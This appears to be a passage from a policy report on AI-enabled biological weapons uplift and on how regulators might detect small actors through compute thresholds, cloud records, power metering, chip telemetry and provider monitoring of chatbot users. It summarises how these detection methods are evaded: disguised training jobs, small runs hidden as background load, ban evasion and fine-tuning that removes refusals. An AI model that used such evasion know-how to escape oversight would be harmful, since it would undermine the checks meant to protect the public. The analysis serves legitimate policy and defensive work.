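Existing trials show a gap between planning and doing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks. "Uplift" in this literature means how much better people do with AI than without it.

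| Year | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant uplift |
| 2024 | 30 experts (Anthropic) | No laboratory work | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | Participants using Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| 2025 | 8 people (Anthropic) | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, too few people to be sure |
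| 2026 | 57 novices | Questions on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift |

The studies used different tasks and scoring rules, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the effects measured on written tasks have grown with newer models. None of the three laboratory trials has found a clear effect, though two of them were very small.

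AI companies have mostly treated their best models as dangerous without claiming to have proved that they are. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, also as a precaution. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario when they used Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.37 when they used only the internet. The graders judged that even the best plans were not fully workable.

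Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a newer model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Two outside experts helped an evaluation company design the scoring. The comparison had too few participants for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

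Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3 to find out how much danger the release would add to what people could already get. This makes sense for a single release. But if every developer compares its new model only with a competitor's latest, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any release looking risky. A comparison with the internet alone, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, avoids this problem.

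Outside researchers can do little to check most of these ratings. The companies choose and pay for the tests, and they have a commercial interest in the results. But a company that only wanted to reassure customers would be unlikely to label its own product high-risk.

### Learning, renting or automating the skill

People who expect small groups to keep failing mainly cite tacit knowledge, which is know-how learned through practice and hard to write down. Aum's record and the low success rate in the novice trial support their view. Professional scientists do not seem to get much laboratory help from AI either. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found AI helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere in research. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists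 to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a survey of 300 industry leaders in which only 1% saw AI delivering value in laboratory work, compared with 54% for regulatory paperwork.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that the term lumps together very different skills. It estimates that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it; learning to run a standard procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months; learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years; and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. It argues that the simplest way to cause harm requires only the basic skills. It adds that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in which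 teams engineer organisms.

The novice trial fits the estimates by Jia and colleagues better than it first appears to. Four weeks' worth of working time is near the bottom of their "weeks to months", so they would expect a high failure rate. More than half of the participants without AI also taught themselves to grow cells, which surprised Hong and colleagues. But the student teams are weaker evidence, because they usually have supervisors and choose harmless projects, and they can ask for help openly. The claim that basic skills suffice matters most, and it is hard to debate in public because the details would be dangerous.

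In the future, small actors may not need the skill themselves. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 experiments over six months, robots carried them out, and the cost of making a test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record. However, people chose the goal and set the limits, and some of the improvement came from better materials that Ginkgo's staff supplied. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists describe a procedure in plain language and immediately get a price for having the robots run it.

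Automated laboratories for hire could let a customer with no laboratory training buy some kinds of work. The customer might still be unable to buy a dangerous project, because these laboratories handle a limited range of tasks and the company can refuse a job. Hiring a laboratory also leaves a supplier with a record of the customer and the request, which is useful to a regulator, while someone who learns the skill at home creates no such record. Monitoring may therefore be harder if amateurs become competent themselves than if they hire a few large companies to do the work.

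Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, said on a RAND podcast (2026) that she worries about more people reaching the expertise needed to create dangerous viruses. This seems a better way to describe the risk than asking whether a complete beginner can create one, because far more people have some biological training than are expert virologists, and they need less help than the trial's participants did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that groups can divide the work and pool their skills, while a person acting alone has to carry out every step. A team of three or four biology graduates with a million dollars is also a small actor, and probably a more serious one than a lone novice.

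On current evidence, the need for hands-on skill still stops most beginners, at least for the first few months. It is a much weaker barrier for trained people.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful next step would be to repeat the novice trial with 2026 models and more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A large effect would support Rodriguez and colleagues' view that bad advice held participants back. If the newer models gave correct advice and people still failed at the same rate, the case that a lack of manual skill is a real barrier would be much stronger.

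A longer trial would test a different part of the disagreement, which is whether participants mainly lack practice or lack a skill that takes years or a mentor to acquire. If they mainly lack practice, success rates should keep rising over six months or a year. Otherwise, the rates should level off.

Researchers also need to test how much AI helps people with some training, alone and in small teams, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of this. METR warns that such trials would be substantially harder to design, and that experts are harder to recruit than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would show where AI helps and where people still get stuck. A trial could also give some participants access to an automated laboratory for a harmless project, to see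 whether paying for the work makes up for a lack of skill.

None of this is very expensive by the standards of AI companies or governments. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, but finding staff was harder than finding the money, since four people had to work on it for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker written tests in between. That schedule suits models on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but people would already have downloaded an open-weight model by the time the result arrived.

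## Can regulators detect AI training?

Training a model takes time, chips and electricity, so a regulator who notices a training run can in principle act before a dangerous model exists. Whether this works for small actors depends on which runs the law requires regulators to look for and how much of a small run outsiders can see.

### Where the law draws its lines

The European Union uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, $10^{23}$ operations, comes from non-binding guidelines on applying its AI Act. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model above this threshold counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, images or video. Anyone who puts such a model on the market must give information to companies that build it into their products and have a policy on complying with copyright law.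 The higher threshold, $10^{25}$ operations, is in the Act itself. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Act presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must then notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and assess and reduce risks such as loss of control over the model. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

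Three US states use a single threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for training a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

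New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern, with the same compute and revenue limits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law exempts companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it will take effect in January 2027. The Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028.

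Legislators left small developers out of these laws on purpose. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they conceded that models from such companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, so that "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier. Such reviews are more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it. If an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed level of performance, the threshold should fall instead, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

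Small projects that modify an existing model or build a specialised biology model can also fall outside the rules. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and a small adaptation might use a millionth. California's law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes specialised biology models of any size. The 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, but the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

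### How much of a small run is visible?

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach the EU's lower line after about 17 trillion tokens.

To turn operations into chips, take Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives its speed as about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Real training runs achieve less than the maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 40% of the capacity does useful work, each chip completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, and a run of $10^{25}$ takes

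$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 6.9 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The figures in the table are for a 90-day run, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts (including its share of the servers and cooling) and costs $2.50 an hour to rent. Rental prices change often, so the costs are only a rough guide.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Chips for 90 days | Power | Rental cost |
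|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small actor with $40,000 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 16,000 | 7 | 10 kW | $40,000 |
| EU lower line | $10^{23}$ | 69,000 | 32 | 45 kW | $170,000 |
| Small actor with $1 million | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 400,000 | 185 | 260 kW | $1 million |
| EU higher line | $10^{25}$ | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $17 million |
| California, New York, Illinois | $10^{26}$ | 69 million | 32,000 | 45 MW | $170 million |

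A small actor who spends $1 million on one training run could cross the EU's lower threshold but would reach only 1/17 of the higher one and about 1/170 of the threshold in the three states. A $40,000 run would stay below all of these thresholds.

Buying the chips costs more. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, then multiplies by 1.64 for the server around it and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, for a total of about $50,000 per chip. The 32 chips for a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP would cost about $1.6 million, which the richest small actors could still afford.

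Regulators can hardly miss the largest training runs. Rahman writes that the biggest AI data centres take up too much space and power to hide, so analysts can follow them with satellite images and electricity grid data. By contrast, a run that draws 45 kilowatts uses about as much electricity as 35 or 40 American homes, and one that draws 10 kilowatts uses about as much as a fast car charger in a garage. If a small actor rents the chips, regulators have no new building to notice, because the run takes place in a data centre that already serves thousands of customers.

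### What cloud companies could report

Regulators mostly learn about training from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found no independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report. It then rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they were to working.

Cloud billing records ranked among the monitoring methods most ready for use. Companies that rent out chips already know how many chip-hours each customer has used, which chips they were, how they were connected and how much power they drew. They collect this information to send invoices and catch fraud, so requiring them to report it would take little new technology. The main gap is that each company's records cover only its own machines, and nobody keeps such records for privately owned chips.

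Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data. This could work well for large developers. But if the warning came at a tenth of the EU's higher threshold, or about 690,000 chip-hours, the million-dollar run in the table would finish without triggering it. A warning at 69,000 chip-hours would catch that run but miss the $40,000 one, and it would also flag every company that keeps 32 chips busy for three months to run a chatbot or simulate the weather.

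Customer screening would identify who is behind an account. Ansari describes checks on the customer's identity, a company's owners and key staff, and the purpose of the work. He rates these checks as feasible in the near term, and easier for one provider than for several that would have to coordinate. The 2023 executive order included identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Even while the order was in force, this reporting requirement did not cover any cluster a small actor could build.

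A check by the cloud company is probably the best opportunity to notice small actors who rent chips, as long as they need a lot of them. The company learns who the customer is and how much computing power they use, but not what they are making.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip registry would cover people who buy AI chips. Owners would have to report when they acquire, sell or scrap one, much as car owners do in many countries. The government could then ask the owner of a large undeclared collection what it is for.

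The strictest proposal Rahman discusses is a draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At Rahman's prices, 16 H100s cost about $800,000 with their servers and network, and they could complete about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations in 90 days. A small actor who bought the 32 chips needed for a run of $10^{23}$ operations would have to register, but one with a few chips would not. Many university departments and start-ups would also have to register. People who plan harm have little reason to register, so the authorities would also need sales records to compare with the register.

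Some researchers want chips to prove their location as well. A server in a known place would send the chip an unpredictable message, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

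Rahman thinks that such reports would let authorities track down undeclared sites. That seems optimistic if they rely on delays alone, because each millisecond of delay adds as much as 150 kilometres of uncertainty. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to find a rented room in a city. Most chips in use today also lack the features that location checks need, so coverage would start low and grow only as owners replaced their hardware.

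Other proposals would have the chip count the operations it performs. Ansari notes that the H100 already has such counters, but that its designers meant them for finding faults and did not protect them against a dishonest owner. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, regulators would have them around 2032 to 2034. By then, on most estimates of falling costs, a small actor could afford training runs that only large companies can pay for today.

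### Listening to the power supply

A regulator who already knows about a data centre could put a meter on its power cable to look for signs of training. In each training step, the chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second across the whole cluster. Running finished models for users (known as inference) usually produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times. The meter would reveal nothing about a model's contents.

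Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well a meter could pick out the rhythm of a training run. Looking for one fixed frequency does not work well because the frequency drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. The researchers therefore tracked the signal as its frequency changed, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

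The method cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. In each piece $j$, it measures how strongly each frequency stands out from the others, giving a value $L_j(k)$ for frequency step $k$. It then looks for the path through the pieces with the highest score

$$V = \frac{1}{N} \max_{k_1,\dots,k_N} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right]$$

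where $N$ is 36 and $\lambda$ is 1. The first sum rewards a path that stays on a strong signal. The second subtracts a penalty each time the path changes frequency, so that the method cannot build a convincing path by jumping between random peaks. It reports training if $V$ is above a set threshold. Kimpson and colleagues chose a threshold of about 0.91 because only 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run scored higher. One example recording of inference scored 0.73.

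In simulations, the method detected every training run when the rhythm was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% when it wandered most. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 59% once the rhythm wandered slightly. A fairly ordinary meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate drops to 33%.

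These results assume that the operator is not hiding anything. The method did worse against deliberate concealment, but even the most successful disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested failed in 87% of day-long simulations and nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

At a false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day contains 288 recordings. Combining the scores from many recordings into one running test reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. If a regulator ran a fresh test each day at 1,000 sites, it would get one or two false alarms a day across the whole country, which a small team could probably investigate.

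Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues now provide one, but all their power recordings were simulated. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but they built the inference model themselves and nobody has checked it against a real data centre. They also warn that the meter detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself. Other repetitive computing, large batches of inference and the hardware's own power controls can all produce a similar rhythm.

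The method is also poorly suited to detecting small actors. In the simulations, the target training run used 90% of the site's computing power. Each site also had four smaller training runs in the background, each using just over 1%, and the researchers set the threshold so that these would not trigger an alarm. A customer who trains a model on 32 rented chips in a data centre with 3,200 is also using 1% of the site, so that training run would count as background.

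A more basic problem is that somebody has to install the meter, so the regulator must already know about the site and have legal access to it. Power metering can check whether a declared data centre is doing what its operator claims, but it cannot find a computer in a rented room.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Sensors inside the chip provide more detail. Nvidia's chips constantly report their processor use, memory use, temperature, power draw and the speed of data moving in and out. These readings, called telemetry, don't reveal the model or the training data.

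Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded telemetry once a second during about 1,400 jobs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to recent data-centre chips. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then trained a classifier of 400 decision trees to tell training from the other jobs.

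The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It was nearly as accurate with only five seconds of readings, so a provider could learn of a training run almost as soon as it started. But on the hardest disguised jobs, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%, and the low end would be no better than guessing.

The classifier is also less accurate on types of chip it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one consumer graphics card and tested it on data-centre chips, it was often right less than half the time. A classifier trained on a wide range of hardware did better on new types. This matters for small actors, who are more likely than large companies to use consumer cards. But proposals for monitoring AI compute generally leave out consumer hardware, and Rahman and Tajdari included it mainly to test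 how well the method generalises.

The reliability of the readings depends on who controls the machine. A cloud company controls its own servers, so it can collect telemetry from a customer's job without relying on the customer. Someone who owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that in that case their method needs hardware protection against tampering.

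Telemetry is therefore most useful for monitoring small actors who rent computing power. Even then, the provider learns only that a customer is training a model, which is legal and very common. If a cloud company ran 100,000 jobs in a month and 20,000 of them were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 19,800 training jobs and wrongly flag about 2,400 others. The provider would have a fairly accurate list of about 22,000 jobs but would not know which of them, if any, was dangerous. To tell a harmful model from a harmless one, it would need information about the data, the customer or the finished model, and telemetry is designed to keep the data and the model private.

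### Training across many sites

Developers who spread one training run over many sites make it harder to detect. Rahman compared several ways for governments to respond. He rejects limits on internet speed as an extreme burden on everyone else, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. He recommends four other measures:

- a chip registry with location checks;
- registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory;
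- rewards and protection for whistleblowers;
- inspections at short notice.

He adds that investigators can look for unusual purchases, as they do in money laundering cases. The memory rule would not apply to ordinary research workstations because these usually have four to eight chips.

Rahman rates the registry and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state opponents. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would extend this idea to illegal exports of AI chips, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for reporting unauthorised training.

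His ratings make sense for the opponent he considers, a well-funded developer with hundreds of sites. Such a developer needs many technicians, any of whom might report it, and must spend millions of dollars on hardware. An individual with seven chips has no technicians, and a group of three friends has few people who might talk. The measures that work best against large secret projects become less effective as the project gets smaller.

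Existing whistleblower laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but only at developers above the $10^{26}$-operation threshold. An engineer at a five-person start-up would have to rely on general employment law. Extending that protection to every AI company would cost regulators little and might reveal a dangerous project at a small firm that compute metering would miss. SB 53 also requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents, but only those involving frontier models.

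### Are compute thresholds worth keeping?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Supporters of compute thresholds don't usually claim that they catch every dangerous model. Heim and Koessler, for example, accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, so they would have a model tested before deciding what its developer must do. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, has published a similar defence that Heim co-wrote.

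The filter keeps the workload small. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A regulator with a few hundred staff could examine 30 models properly.

Critics argue that compute thresholds are set at the wrong level or measure the wrong thing. Ansari considers three assumptions behind the EU's higher threshold problematic: that someone can reliably measure or report the compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the technology changes.

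The training compute of two well-known models supports the second and third of these doubts. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model from China, at $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU's higher threshold and a thirtieth of California's. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold that California adopted the following month.

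Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants lawmakers to regulate companies instead of individual models. In 2025 he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed special duties for developers that spend very large sums on AI research and development. One of their reasons is that developers increasingly improve their systems in ways that the compute used in a single training run does not measure, such as letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Under their approach, OpenAI would be covered as a company even if a particular model fell just below a compute threshold.

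Lawmakers have moved some way towards this view. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is also easier to check than training compute, because accountants and tax authorities already examine it. But this test only decides which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, and a company still has to train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations to count as a frontier developer.

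For large developers, Ball probably has the better argument about who should carry the duties, but compute is still useful for deciding which of their models to test first. The choice of filter makes very little difference for small actors, because their training runs are too small for Heim and Koessler's filter and their budgets are too small for Ball's.

A government could lower the compute threshold until it covered small actors. Covering the million-dollar run in the table would take a threshold of about $5 \times 10^{23}$, and covering the $40,000 run would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$. The lower threshold would apply to anyone who trained a model on seven H100s for three months, including many academic groups and start-ups, and it would become less effective every year as training became more efficient. It would also miss anyone who adapted a published model for a few hundred dollars,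 which is much more practical for most small actors than training their own.

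## Can regulators see how existing AI models are used?

Most small actors will use a model someone else trained. If they use a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the provider has their account details, payment records and conversations, but nobody has such records for an open-weight model run on a private computer. Regulators cannot directly see either kind of use, and usually learn about a hosted user only if the provider tells them.

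### How providers watch their users

Providers handle too many conversations for staff to read, so they start with automated classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden use. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small review team that can ban the account, according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", they may also refer the case to the police.

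Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, and companies employ investigators to look for it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team.

AI providers' identity checks are weaker than a bank's. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the controls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four link each request to an account, but this falls short of full customer screening. Anthropic, for example, asks for identity documents only in certain circumstances. The records are also temporary. OpenAI's developer platform keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days, so an investigator who first hears of a suspect six months after the activity may find few records left.

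Providers also restrict who can use the most sensitive functions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI gives approved researchers and organisations access with fewer automated restrictions. This makes screening easier because the company has to verify only the users who ask for sensitive help.

### What providers noticed, and when

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a future mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided there was no imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The user killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

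The user also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after police named the shooter, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The company says it would refer the first account under its current rules, according to Bruno (2026) in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*. He also warns against assuming a report would have prevented the attack.

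OpenAI did well here on coverage and timeliness, since it knew about the account almost eight months ahead. But the information stayed inside the company, and only the police could have visited the user's home.

More recent reports have reached the police much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman's message to Claude on 26 September 2026. Anthropic's reviewers told the police, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. A South Korean man threatened on 24 November to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic alerted the FBI, which passed the case to the Korean police, and officers searched his flat on 2 December. They found no explosives, and he said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026).

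These users stated their threats plainly. Someone quietly working on a dangerous project leaves a reviewer much less evidence. A closer comparison is a cybercriminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms, some above $100,000. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* (August 2025) reports that he had targeted at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attacks on many victims, some by lone individuals. It warns that investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or one person is behind it.

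The imminence test is least suited to biology. IBTimes UK, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI banned users who sought information about biological weapons and poisons but did not report them to the police. A biological project could take months, and for most of that time no attack would be imminent. A company could therefore follow its own rule and still not report the users a biosecurity agency would most want to know about.

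Human reviewers can also clear the wrong person. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI suspended a man's account over content about "mass casualty weapons", then restored it after a human review. The police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

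### What providers have to report

In the United States, AI companies decide almost entirely for themselves whether to report a user. No federal rule requires them to report people who ask a model how to hurt or kill, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the same investigation. The state laws on frontier AI require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a customer asking suspicious questions does not in itself count as one.

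Canada's government responded to the shooting with Bill C-34. As Bruno describes it, the bill would require chatbot providers to reduce harmful outputs, direct some users in crisis to human help and publish plans showing whether their safeguards work. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting* reports that officials expect Parliament to take about a year to pass the bill, and that a new regulator would take another 18 months to set up. The regulator would therefore be in place in late 2028 at the earliest.

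Requiring AI companies to look for dangerous users is controversial. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) points out that an earlier Canadian bill deliberately excluded private messages and, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse, did not require companies to search for harmful content. He argues that a conversation with a chatbot is more like a private message than a public post. Bruno worries that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but also that outsiders cannot examine a reporting threshold that a company sets for itself.

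A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. The large providers already scan conversations, so the law could require them to report only findings that meet a published threshold. For weapons that could kill many people, a sufficiently serious and specific request could meet that threshold even if no attack is imminent. The law would still need an exception for the many scientists and students who ask about pathogens for good reasons.

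Regulators can also struggle to get records after an incident. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case.

Companies share some information voluntarily. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to investigate a Cambodian group and pass further leads to other companies and the authorities. Such exchanges matter because each company sees only part of what a user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI rarely stay on one platform and sometimes use several models. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that governments don't have the companies' data on suspicious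 users and the companies don't have classified intelligence. They propose joint teams with security clearance who could see both.

The formula for effective monitoring needs another factor here, because the organisation that notices a dangerous user is not the one that can step in. Let $h$ be the share of dangerous users who use hosted models, $m$ the share of those whom the provider misses, $r$ the share of recognised cases that it reports, and $t$ the share of reports that arrive in time. The chance that the authorities hear about a dangerous user in time is then

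$$P = h \times (1 - m) \times r \times t$$

As an invented example, suppose that half of dangerous users choose hosted models, providers miss 20% of them and report a third of the rest, and 80% of reports arrive in time. Then $P$ is about 11%. If providers reported 90% of the cases they recognised, $P$ would rise to about 29%. Better reporting could not lift $P$ above 50% in this example, because the other half of dangerous users have no provider.

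### Models on private hardware

Ansari rated the technical readiness of 20 ways of governing how people use finished models. Fifteen, including usage records, output filters and account suspension, already have a technical basis in commercial products. He also rated 13 of the 20 as adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users and three against the most capable users. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

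The ratings apply to models run by a commercial provider. For a model on a private computer with no connection to a provider, Ansari finds "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Such a model keeps its developer's training to refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari cites research showing that further training can disable that refusal behavior.

Decentralised networks fall in between. They split a model across many people's machines, possibly in several countries, so that each machine handles only a fragment of a request. An outsider could at least try to monitor the network. But Ansari expects controls that depend on one country's law to lose force when the work is split this way.

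His fallback for private use is to monitor the chips. That helps little with small actors, since proposals for monitoring chips mostly leave out consumer hardware.

The hardware a person needs to run a model depends on the model's size. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory and fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, or at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With servers and networking, seven H100s would cost about $350,000 to buy at the prices used earlier, or $17.50 an hour to rent.

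Most small actors who want to run the largest open-weight models would therefore rent chips, which again involves a supplier. But renting seven chips for 100 hours costs $1,750 and uses 700 chip-hours. That is about 1% of even the lower warning level considered for training runs, so the supplier would have no obvious reason to take an interest.

### Models published abroad

A national regulator can set conditions for developers in its own country before they publish a model, but it has much less power over developers abroad. It can fine a foreign company that does business in the country, but a company that only publishes model files online may have no office, customers or assets there. Chinese companies published both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, and a user in Europe or America can run either model without further contact with its developer.

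A regulator with authority over the developer therefore has its best chance to act when the developer is deciding whether to release a model. A government could require tests before publication, including tests of a version that evaluators have retrained to stop refusing requests. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for some months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. For models from abroad, a government would need an agreement with the developer's government.

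A regulator could also ask a website in its own country that hosts model files to remove a dangerous model, identify the people who download it, or keep records of downloads. These measures would reduce casual access and might help a later investigation, but they would do little against people who already have a copy or find one on another site.

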